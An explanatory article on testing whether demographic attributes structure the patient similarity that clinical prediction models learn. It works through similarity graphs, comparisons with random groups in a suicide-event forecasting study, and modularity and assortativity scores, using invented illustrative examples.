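# Testing whether demographic groups structure the patient similarity a clinical model learns: graph modularity and random-group baselines

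## What is learned similarity, and why ask whether demographics shape it?

Clinical prediction models estimate the chance that a patient has or will develop a condition. Many apply a single formula to every patient. Others estimate how similar any two patients are and use the records of similar patients to help predict each patient's outcome. When a model infers these similarities from data instead of following a rule that a clinician wrote, the result is a learned similarity, a number for each pair of patients that expresses how alike the model treats them.

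The model learns these similarities during training. They may follow symptoms or diagnoses, but they may also follow gender, age or education, so that the model treats women as similar mostly to other women, for example. An auditor who has the similarities and the patients' demographic labels can check whether this happens. *Improving Forecasts of Suicide Attempts for Patients with Little Data* (Hang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary check of this kind on a model that forecasts suicide-related events from smartphone surveys.

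### From patient to point to graph

To compare patients, a computer needs to represent each one as a point in a space, and the simplest way to do this is to list the patient's features. *Onco-Hem Connectome* (Vasii, Colibășanu and colleagues, 2026) describes 298 blood-cancer inpatients by their age, sex, illness scores, hospital stays and drugs, so the space has one dimension for each feature listed.

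A neural network can instead learn its own coordinates. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) used records from Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. They wrote out the events of each child's first day in hospital as one string of text and trained a medical language model to tell short stays from long ones. They then used the network's internal list of numbers for each child, called an embedding, as that child's coordinates. The suicide-risk model of Hang and colleagues gives each patient a code of three numbers and learns these codes along with the rest of the model, so patients whose survey answers relate to later crises in the same way tend to have similar codes.

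A kernel is a function that turns the positions of two points into a similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between the points and w is the kernel's width. It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger w makes it fall more slowly. *Network Analysis for Uncovering the Relationship between Host Response and Clinical Factors* (Sova, Kudelka and colleagues, 2022) used a Gaussian function this way on data from 250 people who had had COVID-19. Rigny's and Vasii's groups used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two patients' lists of numbers, treated as vectors, and ranges from −1 to 1.

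This example uses four patients in a two-dimensional space and a Gaussian kernel of width 1. The patients and their positions are invented for illustration, so none of the numbers calculated from them here or below come from a study.

| Patient and position | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, woman, 19, at (0, 0) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Ben, man, 22, at (0, 0.5) | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
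| Cleo, woman, 51, at (2, 0) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Dan, man, 47, at (1.5, 1) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1 |

Ana and Ben are half a unit apart, so their similarity is exp(−0.125), or 0.88. Ana and Cleo are two units apart, so theirs is 0.14. Doubling the kernel width would raise Ana and Cleo's similarity to 0.61 but Ana and Ben's only to 0.97, so a wider kernel makes it harder to tell close pairs from distant ones.

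The table becomes a similarity graph when each patient is a node and every pair is joined by an edge weighted by their similarity. The graph omits the table's diagonal, since a patient's similarity to themselves carries no information. Some researchers also delete weak edges. Vasii and colleagues kept only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, which left 4,179 edges, about a tenth of those possible, and removed three patients from the network. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.5 would leave two edges, Ana with Ben and Cleo with Dan. The analyst chooses the width and the cut-off, and both choices change the graph before anyone looks at a demographic label.

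### What medicine uses it for

One use of patient similarity is to borrow data from other patients. A patient who enrolled last week has too little history to support their own model, and a model fitted to everybody describes an average person. Krikella and Dubin (2025), in *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration*, fit a new model for each new patient using only the most similar past patients. In their simulations with 16,000 artificial patients, the ability to rank people by risk improved slightly as the pool of similar patients grew, then deteriorated quickly. Hang's group instead uses data from all other patients and gives more weight to the more similar ones.

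Clinical systems also use similarity to retrieve past cases. The system in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* searches more than 2,000 decisions by a hospital's tumour board, a meeting of cancer specialists, for cases with a comparable history or diagnosis. Rigny and colleagues showed clinicians three similar past patients for each of 25 intensive-care cases. The clinicians rated the usefulness of these matches at 4.2 out of 10 on admission and 4.4 two weeks later. The researchers took these middling scores to mean that the matches added something without repeating what doctors already knew, but moderate relevance could also explain the scores.

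A third use is to look for subtypes, clusters of patients who resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Sova's group found that clusters built from three immune measurements largely separated patients who had been severely ill with COVID-19 from those with milder disease. The blood-cancer network, whose inputs included age and sex, split into five communities. These differed in age, though much less than in the number of other illnesses (an effect size of 0.125 against 0.650). They did not differ detectably in sex, so including an attribute in a similarity measure does not guarantee that the resulting groups will differ in it.

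Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* that deleting race from a model's inputs does not remove its influence, because race is often correlated with postcode, income and disease risk, which stay in the data. The training target also affects whether demographics shape learned similarity. In *Clinician-deployable deep hypergraph model integrating clinical and CT radiomics predicts immunotherapy outcomes*, two lung-cancer patients count as alike in training if both went more than nine months without their disease progressing, or both went less. A network then learns to estimate that likeness from nine characteristics, including sex and age. If men and women in the training data had different outcomes, for whatever reason, the network can learn to rate them as less alike.

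Whether similarity follows demographic lines matters most for patients with little data of their own, because their forecasts depend most on similar patients. If it does, their forecasts are based on patients from their own group and reflect any distortions in that group's records. If it doesn't, forecasts for patients from a small group are based mainly on the majority, whose illness may progress differently.

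### Three questions that an audit can ask

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, age or sexual orientation, that the law prohibits as a basis for unfair treatment or that raises special concern. Lists of these attributes vary. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) cites Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act, which covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability in healthcare. The ethics framework *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* also names sexual orientation and religion. Education appears on neither list, but auditors can examine it in the same way. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in medicine, some of these attributes may reflect biological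 differences that legitimately influence health.

A fairness audit measures whether a model's inner workings or outputs differ according to patients' recorded attributes. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends that developers address fairness, but *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* describes adherence to such guidelines as historically very poor.

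An auditor can ask whether a model's representation of patients contains a demographic attribute, whether that attribute organises the similarity between patients, or whether the predictions treat groups differently. These questions are easy to confuse, and they often have different answers.

To find out whether a model's representation contains an attribute, researchers freeze the model and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the model's internal numbers. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports this test on models that detect disease in chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. Their representations held substantial information about age, race and sex, although the models had not been trained to predict these attributes. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that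 a similar probe on a general-purpose chest X-ray model predicted demographic attributes better than three experienced radiologists did from the same 480 images.

A representation can contain an attribute without being organised by it. In the invented example, gender is fully recoverable because both women have a second coordinate of 0 and both men have 0.5 or more, so a straight line separates them. Yet same-gender pairs have an average similarity of only 0.21, against 0.43 for mixed pairs. Pairs of similar age average 0.71, and pairs of different age 0.18. A probe would find both attributes, but only age structures the similarity graph. Such averages mean little with four patients and can mislead when groups are unequal, so auditors use modularity, a score that compares the similarity within groups with the similarity expected by chance.

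Neither result shows whether the model's predictions differ between groups. The invented model could still use the second coordinate directly to assign both men a higher risk. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* (Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools for Norwegian spine surgery, built from the same inputs. One predicts disability a year after an operation, and the other retrieves the 50 most similar past patients. The retrieval tool matches sex exactly, so all of a patient's neighbours are of the same sex, yet the prediction tool's errors were almost the same for men and women. The pattern was reversed for native language. The retrieval tool found about equally close matches for native and non-native Norwegian speakers, but the prediction tool consistently underestimated non-native speakers' improvement. On a 100-point scale, its mean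 error among patients with spinal stenosis was −4.3 points for non-native speakers and 0.3 for native speakers. Among patients with a herniated disc, the corresponding errors were −1.9 and 1.3.

The researchers judged these gaps too small to matter in practice because they are smaller than the questionnaire's measurement error of around 6 points. That threshold is better suited to a single patient's score than to a group average, in which random errors largely cancel. Patients in every group could also have close matches mostly within their own group, so similar distances across groups don't by themselves show whether language organises the similarity.

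### Group fairness, individual fairness and the choice of a measure

Most audits examine a model's predictions, and most use group fairness, which compares outcomes or errors across groups. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with an intensive-care alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under statistical parity, the alert flags the same share of Black and white patients. Under equal opportunity, it flags the same share of Black and white patients who go on to develop sepsis. Of the 63 fairness metrics that Matos and colleagues collected for clinical prediction models, 61 compare groups, and all 35 studies in the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues relied on group fairness metrics.

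Equal selection rates across groups can hide poor treatment of individuals within them. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a decision-maker who selects from both groups at the same rate but deliberately chooses unqualified members of the minority, so that their failure will justify later discrimination. A clinical counterpart would be an alert that flags one patient in five in both groups, but picks the sickest fifth in one and a random fifth in the other.

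Their alternative is individual fairness: people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. Formally,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people on a scale from 0 to 1, M(x) is the set of probabilities the classifier assigns to person x's possible outcomes, and D measures how far two such sets differ. If two patients are 0.1 apart, their chances of triggering the alert may differ by at most ten percentage points.

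Individual fairness therefore depends on the choice of d. Dwork and colleagues wanted d to be public and open to continual revision, and imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would supply it. They also proved that the largest gap in treatment that individual fairness allows between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them, which is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that the members of one group must be moved to match the distribution of the other.

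If we rescale the distances in the invented example so that the farthest pair is 1 apart, moving the women onto the men takes an average of 0.39, and moving the younger pair onto the older pair takes 0.87. A classifier could therefore satisfy individual fairness while flagging younger and older patients at rates 87 percentage points apart, but men and women at rates no more than 39 points apart. The classifier need not produce gaps this large, but the farther apart a similarity measure places two groups, the larger the gap that individual fairness permits.

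Agreeing on a measure has been hard. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) calls the choice "a delicate matter" that could require sociologists, legal scholars and specialists in the field, and proposes asking a panel of experts to score only a small sample of pairs. Medical systems have long computed similarity for other purposes. Dwork's group suggested one as a possible starting point, a cardiology project that used heart recordings and physicians' reports to find similar past patients. They noted that it did not yet provide the distance they needed.

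A learned similarity is a convenient substitute because it already exists for every pair, but no regulator or panel has agreed to it, and using it to judge the model that produced it is circular. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, give a standard score for individual fairness called consistency, which is 1 minus the average difference in prediction between pairs of people, weighted by their similarity. If the weights are the model's own similarities, a model that sorts patients by age and then predicts by age can score close to perfect, because the pairs with different predictions are the ones it has already placed far apart. An auditor has to test the similarities themselves against the demographic labels to detect that sorting.

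## Does grouping patients by demographics forecast better than grouping them at random?

An auditor can test demographic groups without a similarity graph. If patients of the same gender or age follow similar paths into a crisis, models fitted to each demographic group should forecast better than models fitted to random groups. Hang and colleagues made this comparison while developing their similarity model, and the models fitted to demographic groups mostly forecast worse.

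### The patients and the task

The researchers recruited 623 people with suicidal thoughts or recent suicidal behaviour at two Boston-area hospitals. The 315 adults came from a psychiatric emergency service and the 308 adolescents, aged 12 to 19, came from an inpatient unit. For three months, an app prompted them six times a day to rate, from 0 to 10, their urge to die, their intent, their ability to resist, and 16 feelings such as hopelessness, anger and worry. Psychologists call this method ecological momentary assessment.

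The task is to forecast from a survey whether the patient will have a suicide-related event within the next week. *Latent Similarity Gaussian Processes* (Yacoby, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, defines such an event as self-injury with some intent to die, or a hospital visit meant to avert a suicide attempt. A survey is positive if an event followed within seven days and negative otherwise.

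Hang's group kept only patients with at least three positive and three negative surveys, so that the training, validation and test data could each include one of each kind. This left 75 patients and 14,794 surveys, or about 197 per patient. (An earlier version of the paper gave 77 patients and 14,763 surveys.) The filter removed 88% of the people recruited, including everyone without an event. The researchers acknowledge that, in practice, their method would need at least one recorded event from each patient.

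They trained the models on half of the surveys, used a quarter to choose settings and a quarter to test the forecasts, and repeated the experiments on five different splits of the data.

### One model for everyone, or one for each patient

The simplest approach is to fit a single model to all 75 patients. Hang's group scored forecasts with several metrics, including AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive survey above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted survey answers, scored 0.68. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcomes of the one or two most similar surveys, scored 0.70. A Gaussian process, a more flexible method that uses a kernel to compare surveys, scored 0.74.

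In the conference talk *cold start prediction of suicide related events*, Hang (2026) gives a reason why pooling hurts: one patient's risk may stem from anxiety and another's from hopelessness, so their data conflict when a single model combines them.

An idiographic model, at the other extreme, learns from one patient's data alone. *Building personalized machine learning models using real-time monitoring data* describes such models for 89 people who had recently visited a psychiatric hospital, with an average of 311 survey responses each. The best of them explained about 17% of the variation in suicidal urges. Every survey that asks about urges supplies a training example for that task, but events are much rarer. A patient who only just passed Hang's filter has three positive surveys, and only one of them goes into the training data. In Hang's study, idiographic models did better overall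 than the single model but overfitted for patients with little data, learning chance patterns in the training surveys that did not recur in the test surveys.

The study's design also favours idiographic models. The filter guarantees that each model has at least one positive survey to learn from. The data are split without regard to time order, and one event can make as many as 42 surveys positive (six a day for seven days). Surveys made positive by the same event can therefore end up in both the training and the test data, and a model fitted to a patient's Tuesday survey can easily predict Wednesday's. Hang and colleagues therefore interpret their results as evidence that patients differ in ways a model can recover, not as an estimate of how well the forecasts would work in a clinic.

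Yacoby and colleagues removed both advantages. They kept 497 patients and 76,798 surveys, even though 81.7% of the patients had no event. They trained each model on the earlier part of every patient's timeline, tested it on a later part, and never split a run of positive surveys between the two. For patients whose first event came in the test period, idiographic models did no better than chance because their training data contained no events.

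The follow-up also tried hierarchical models, which give everyone a shared trend and let each patient deviate from it. A patient without past events offers little evidence of a deviation, so the forecast relies on the shared trend. The new similarity model had higher within-patient average precision than all of these alternatives, whether the training data covered 30%, 50% or 80% of each timeline. This score is high when a patient's positive surveys rank near the top of that patient's own surveys. The model's advantage over a version without patient similarity came from patients whose first event fell in the test period. These comparisons are based on few events, with 69, 57 and 31 episodes in the three test periods.

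### Random groups improve the forecasts

Fitting one model per subgroup can be a compromise between a single model for everyone, which may be too coarse, and a model for each patient, which may have too little data. Hang and colleagues tested this idea with meaningless groups. They split the patients at random into G groups, fitted one model per group and scored the forecasts, repeating the split ten times for each value of G. Performance rose with G on nearly all metrics.

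They then grouped patients by demographic attributes and compared each grouping with random ones that had the same number of groups. The demographic groupings mostly gave worse forecasts.

Several attributes failed to beat random grouping, but because they overlap, this is weaker evidence than several independent failures would be. Age and education are related in this study because it includes 14-year-olds, who are unlikely to have degrees. Age also overlaps with the place of recruitment, since the adolescents came from the inpatient unit and the adults from the emergency service. A gain from grouping by age could therefore have reflected differences between the two services.

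Splitting patients into random groups improves forecasts, even though the members are not matched on anything, because each patient's own data makes up a larger share of the data behind their forecast. If all patients have equal amounts of data, that share is 1.3% in a single model of 75 patients and a third in a random group of three. When the number of groups, G, reaches 75, every group has one member and every model is idiographic, meaning it is fitted to one patient's data.

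An invented example shows when this helps. Suppose that a single number describes how strongly anxiety raises each patient's risk, and that this number varies between patients with a variance of 4. An estimate from one patient's data contains random error with a variance of 1. Each group's model uses the average of its members' estimates. For a patient in a group of m people, the expected squared error is then

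4(1 − 1/m) + 1/m.

The first term comes from the other members, whose true values differ from the patient's. The second comes from random error, which averages out in larger groups.

| Random groups | Patients per group | Patient's share of the group's data | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.3% | 3.96 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.7% | 3.80 |
| 25 | 3 | 33% | 3.00 |
| 75 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |

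The error falls steadily as the number of groups increases, even though the groups are random. This happens because patients differ from one another by more than the random error in their own data. If that random error had a variance of 9 instead of 1, the expected squared error would rise from 4.07 with one group to 9 with 75, and pooling everyone would be best. The rise in performance that Hang and colleagues observed therefore fits a cohort in which patients differ a lot and each has enough data for those differences to be detected.

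Other mechanisms could produce the same rise. When a patient's surveys from the same week appear in both training and test data, they help a model more if that patient makes up more of its group. Smaller groups also bring each model closer to its members' usual rate of events. Yacoby and colleagues point out that a forecast that never changes for a given patient can still score well when a metric ranks all patients' surveys together, because it separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Such a forecast cannot distinguish a patient's dangerous weeks from their safer ones. Where the score pools patients, part of the gain from random groups could come from separating patients by their overall risk.

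The rise is unlikely to continue up to one model per patient in an ordinary clinic. Most patients in the follow-up had no events, and a model fitted only to such a patient cannot learn what precedes an event. The follow-up did not repeat the random-grouping experiment, so the random-grouping result is based only on the 75 filtered patients.

### A gain from subgroups does not make them real

Suppose a researcher sorts the 75 invented patients into 25 "subtypes" of three, using a method that is in fact arbitrary. Fitting one model per subtype, instead of a single model for all patients, cuts the expected squared error by about a quarter, from 3.96 to 3.00. Any other 25 groups of three would have done as well, so the improvement is not evidence for the subtypes. A researcher who compared them only with the single model, and not with random groups, could mistake the improvement for strong support.

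Clinical research has many subgroups that could mislead in this way. In *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters*, Harrell (2024) calls clustering patients into new "phenotypes" a fad and complains that researchers rarely validate the clusters even statistically. He asks them to check that each cluster's members are close together and that the clusters keep the important information in the variables used to form them.

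Even a compact cluster may be unrelated to the outcome. *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (2026), a scoping review, found that the studies in biomedical and public health journals all clustered patients by their characteristics first and considered the outcome only afterwards. It warns that clusters unrelated to the outcome only add noise to a prediction. That warning fits a shared model that uses the cluster label as one more input. When researchers fit a separate model to each cluster, as in Hang's experiment, meaningless clusters can improve the forecasts, which makes them harder to detect. The review also found that nearly all the models it covered relied on a single clustering and did not quantify its uncertainty.

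Hang and colleagues also hypothesized from their results that similarity between patients is a matter of degree, with no sharp subtypes, and that a model has to infer it from data. Comparing forecasts with those from random groups cannot test whether subtypes exist, because random groups would mix them. Suppose the invented patients came in two equally common types, with values 2 above and 2 below the average. The variance would still be 4, and random groups would still produce the errors in the table. Grouping patients by their true type would reduce the expected squared error to 0.03 with only two models, compared with 1.00 for the idiographic models. The poor forecasts from demographic groups are evidence against types based on demographics, but patients may still fall into types of some other kind.

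### Were the random groups a fair comparison?

If a demographic label carried no information about how patients' survey answers relate to their risk, grouping by it would be equivalent to grouping at random, and it should forecast better than the typical random grouping about half the time. Demographic groupings that mostly do worse need an explanation, and one possibility is group size.

The study uses the same number of random groups as demographic groups, but it does not report whether their sizes match. Demographic groups often differ greatly in size, while a random split may produce groups of similar size. The following calculations illustrate the difference but do not use the study's group sizes.

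A label that divides 75 patients roughly 85/15 gives groups of 64 and 11. Because most patients are in the large group, the average patient's model is shared by about 56 patients, compared with 37.5 under an even split. The uneven split therefore leaves most patients in nearly the same position as a single model for everyone. If smaller groups forecast better, the label could forecast worse than an even random split just because of its group sizes.

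Whether it does lose depends on how fast performance improves as groups shrink. In the invented example above, the expected squared error is 3.95 for the 64 patients in the large group and 3.73 for the 11 in the small group. The average over all 75 patients is 3.92, exactly the same as for two equal groups, because the patients in the small group gain enough to make up for the smaller gains of the other 64.

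The cancellation occurs because the error in that example falls linearly with the number of groups. If each halving of a patient's group instead raised their AUROC by 0.02, going from one group to two would help as much as going from two to four. An even split would then gain 0.020 over the single model, while the 64/11 split would gain only 0.012 on average. An uninformative label with the 64/11 split would therefore seem to forecast worse than evenly split random groups by 0.008.

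More generally, when a score averages over patients, uneven groups are at a disadvantage if each added group improves the score by less than the last. The study's curve of performance against G therefore bears on the objection. Any score with a maximum of 1 must flatten eventually, but it need not do so at the small numbers of groups that most demographic attributes produce.

A fairer control would shuffle the demographic labels among the patients. Each shuffle of the 64/11 label would again produce groups of 64 and 11, but with random members. The researchers would fit one model per shuffled group, score the forecasts as before and repeat this many times. If the real grouping scored near the middle of the shuffled ones, its earlier loss to random groups would be an effect of group size. If it scored below nearly all of them, patients with the same label would be less useful for predicting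 one another's risk than patients chosen at random, which would be surprising. Ten shuffles would be too few to establish a gain or a loss, since an uninformative label has a one in eleven chance of scoring below all ten.

Shuffling the labels would also break any link between a patient's label and how much data that patient has. If women completed more surveys than men, a difference in forecast accuracy between the real and shuffled groups could come from the number of surveys or from which patients were grouped together. An auditor could check this by comparing survey counts across the groups, or by shuffling labels only among patients with similar counts.

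The missing control weakens the claim that demographic groups are worse than random ones more than it weakens the claim that they offer no large advantage. In the invented example, a two-group label that explained only a tenth of the variance between patients would lower the expected squared error to 3.53, and random groupings would need about twelve groups to match that. Unequal group sizes could make a useless label slightly harmful, but they would be unlikely to hide a label that captured much of how patients' paths into crisis differ.

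## How does modularity measure whether a demographic group holds together?

The comparison with random groups tests demographics indirectly, through the forecasts of many separately fitted models. Modularity tests them on the similarity graph itself. It takes the share of all similarity that joins patients of the same group, then subtracts the share expected if each patient kept the same total similarity but had random partners. For a given label, such as gender, the score is

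Q = sum over groups of [I/W − (S/W)²].

W is the total weight of the graph, counting each pair of patients twice, once for each patient. I is the weight between members of the group, counted the same way. S is the sum of each member's similarities to every other patient, inside or outside the group, so S/W is the group's share of all the similarity in the graph.

The first term alone can be high even when the edges are unrelated to the groups. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives the example of a network with 98 nodes in one group and 2 in the other, where edges are placed without regard to group. About 96% of the edges still fall within a group, because almost every node belongs to the larger one. The second term corrects for this. If the larger group holds 98% of the weight, two randomly chosen edge ends both fall in it with probability 0.98², and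 they fall in the same group with probability 0.98² + 0.02², or about 0.96.

### A graph of six patients

The following patients and similarities are invented for illustration.

| Patient | Eva | Fay | Hal | Gia | Ian | Jon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, woman, 20 | – | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Fay, woman, 23 | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Hal, man, 21 | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
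| Gia, woman, 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Ian, man, 54 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Jon, man, 48 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 |

The totals add up to 10, so W = 10. The three younger patients have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 with one another, which makes 2.2, or 4.4 in both directions. Their totals add up to 5.4. For the three older patients, the corresponding figures are 3.6 and 4.6. The score for age is therefore

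Q = (0.44 − 0.54²) + (0.36 − 0.46²) = 0.148 + 0.148 = 0.30.

For gender, the weight inside the groups is 2.2 for women and 1.6 for men, and the totals are 5.3 and 4.7:

Q = (0.22 − 0.53²) + (0.16 − 0.47²) = −0.061 − 0.061 = −0.12.

Most of the negative score comes from the graph's small size rather than from patients of the same gender being less alike than expected. The second term includes the chance of pairing a patient with themselves, but the graph has no such edges. If all 15 pairs were equally similar, two groups of three would score −0.10. With two groups of 50, the score would be only −0.005.

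### What the random comparison keeps fixed

The formula compares each pair's actual similarity with an expected similarity, which is the product of the two patients' totals divided by W. Network researchers call this baseline the configuration model. Eva and Fay have an expected similarity of 1.9 × 1.8 / 10, or 0.34, and an actual similarity of 0.9. Eva and Gia have an expected similarity of 0.30 and an actual similarity of 0.1.

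In *Community detection in networks*, Newman (2016) explains that a simpler baseline, which spreads edges evenly over all pairs of nodes, works badly because nodes with many connections are more likely to connect to one another whatever their group. In a patient graph, someone near the middle of the model's space is fairly similar to everybody. A group of such patients would have high internal similarity even if its members were no closer to one another than to outsiders. Keeping each patient's total similarity fixed in the baseline stops that group from scoring well.

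The formula originally counted edges that either exist or don't. Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, extended it to weighted edges by treating an edge of weight 9 as nine parallel edges of weight 1. In units of 0.1, Eva and Fay's similarity of 0.9 becomes nine edges, and Eva and Gia's similarity of 0.1 becomes one. The weights must express closeness and never be negative. Newman notes that air traffic would be unsuitable, because heavy traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo does not make them similar places. A learned similarity expresses closeness by design, but it can be negative.

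Some versions of the formula multiply the second term by a resolution parameter, γ. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the score for age in the six-patient graph from 0.30 to 0.05, and lowering it to 0.5 raises the score to 0.55. Hang and colleagues include γ in their formula and note that researchers commonly set it to 1. Algorithms that search for communities tend to merge small ones in large networks, and γ is meant to help with this. The problem doesn't arise for an auditor, whose groups are already fixed by the label. With any value other than 1, a score of zero would also no longer mark the expected level of similarity.

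### Scoring a label is different from searching for communities

Modularity grew out of work on groups defined by known labels. In *Mixing patterns in networks* (2002), Newman measured how strongly people form ties with others of the same race, language or age, a tendency called assortative mixing. In *Mixing patterns and community structure in networks*, Newman and Girvan suggested that assortative mixing could explain why many networks contain communities, groups with dense connections inside and sparse connections between them.

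Their algorithm for finding communities divided every network, even a random one. In 2004, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, they adapted the measure of assortative mixing to judge these divisions and named it modularity (Q). Most later researchers search for the division with the highest Q. An exact search is too slow on large networks, so they use approximate methods, such as the Louvain algorithm, which is among the most popular.

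The six-patient graph is small enough to check all 203 ways of dividing the patients into groups. Dividing them by age gives the highest modularity, because patients close in age are always more similar than expected and all other pairs are less similar than expected. A search for the highest modularity would therefore find the age groups without using anyone's age.

Community searches on real networks sometimes find demographic groups. Newman and Girvan cite a network of early jazz musicians that split into two communities along racial lines. Newman's weighted algorithm divided 16 rhesus monkeys, linked by how often they groomed one another, into a female community, a mostly male community and two outsider males. Without the weights, it found no communities. An auditor who deletes weak edges and treats the rest as equal could likewise lose a demographic pattern.

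In an audit, the auditor fixes the groups in advance and calculates one score instead of searching for the division that scores highest. A low score for gender therefore does not mean that the graph lacks structure, since another grouping may score much higher. Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, but this benchmark doesn't carry over to audits because those scores are the best among many divisions. Some demographic groupings also cannot reach 0.3 even when the groups are completely separate.

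### Turning Q into a ratio of similarities

For two large groups of equal size that hold equal shares of the similarity, Q has a simple interpretation. The expected share of similarity within groups is 0.5² + 0.5², or one half. The actual share is therefore 0.5 + Q, which leaves 0.5 − Q between groups. In large groups, about half of all pairs are within a group and half are between groups, so the ratio of the average similarities is

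within / between = (0.5 + Q)/(0.5 − Q) = (1 + 2Q)/(1 − 2Q).

A Q of 0.10 means that patients are on average 1.5 times as similar to members of their own group as to members of the other. A Q of 0.05 means a ratio of 1.22, and a Q of 0.20 means a ratio of 2.33. Scores close to zero can therefore represent substantial differences in similarity.

With G equal groups, the ratio becomes (1 + GQ)/(1 − GQ/(G − 1)). For four groups, a Q of 0.10 gives a ratio of about 1.6.

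The formula is unreliable for small graphs. In the six-patient example, the average similarity is 0.67 for pairs of similar age and 0.11 for other pairs. That is a ratio of 6, but the formula gives 3.9. An auditor can avoid this error by calculating the two averages directly. Either way, the ratio depends on the kernel's width.

### The ceiling and the assortativity coefficient

Q is largest when all similarity lies within groups and none between them. The first terms then add up to 1, so the ceiling is

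1 − sum over groups of (S/W)².

Two groups with equal shares of the similarity have a maximum modularity of 0.50, and four have a maximum of 0.75. If one group holds 85% of the similarity and the other 15%, the maximum is 1 − 0.7225 − 0.0225, or about 0.26. A gender score of 0.20 would be 40% of the maximum with an even split but 78% with an 85/15 split. Hang's group also argues that a modularity score can be interpreted only against the maximum for its own grouping.

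Dividing Q by its maximum gives Newman's assortativity coefficient. It equals 1 when no edges connect different groups and 0 when the within-group share matches the share expected from the group totals. For age, the six-patient graph has a maximum Q of 0.497, so its coefficient is 0.297/0.497, or 0.60.

Newman applied the coefficient to a 1992 survey of heterosexual partnerships in San Francisco, which sorted people into four racial categories. Adding up the entries in the published table shows that about 74% of partnerships were within a category, against 31% expected by chance. Dividing the difference, 0.43, by its maximum possible value, 0.69, gives a coefficient of 0.62.

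When Newman and Girvan introduced modularity, they did not divide it by its maximum because they found that this masked useful information. The undivided score suits a search for the best division of one network, which requires a single score to compare the candidates. An auditor comparing gender with education also needs the coefficient, which does divide by the maximum, because the two labels may have very different maximums.

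The coefficient's minimum value depends on the number of groups and their shares. If no similarity lies within groups, the coefficient is −1 for two groups with equal shares but −0.33 for four. Newman defends this because random mixing among several groups already pairs mostly people from different groups, so a random network should score closer to one with no within-group edges than to one with only within-group edges. Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider it a defect and argue that all networks with no within-group edges should receive the same score. The dispute matters little to an auditor looking for groups that hold together.

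### Unequal groups lower the coefficient as well

Dividing by the ceiling does not fully correct for group size. In the following illustrative calculation, two large groups have the same average internal similarity. The first column compares this internal similarity with the similarity between the groups.

| Within / between | Q, 50/50 split | Coefficient, 50/50 | Q, 85/15 split | Coefficient, 85/15 |
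|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Nothing between | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

When patients are 1.5 times as similar within groups as between them, the coefficient is 0.20 for an even split but 0.10 for an 85/15 split. Patients in the smaller group have few other members to be similar to, so most of their total similarity is still to patients in the majority.

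The last row also shows why an auditor should calculate the ceiling from shares of similarity rather than head counts. With complete separation, the smaller group has 15% of the patients but only 3% of the similarity, because each member has few partners. The ceiling is therefore 0.06, rather than the 0.26 calculated from head counts. For that group to reach 0.26, its members would have to be 5.7 times as similar to one another as the majority's members are.

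*On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (Karimi and Oliveira, 2022) describes the same weakness. In simulated networks with a fixed, strong tendency to connect within groups, the coefficient fell from 0.6 towards 0 as the minority shrank. On the programming platform GitHub, where women made up 6% of the network, the coefficient for gender was 0.04, and the paper's edge counts imply a Q of 0.004. Among computer scientists who wrote papers together, the minority's share of the network rose from 11% to 21% between 1980 and 2010. The coefficient rose from 0.06 to 0.10 over the same period, which on its own would look like growing separation by gender.

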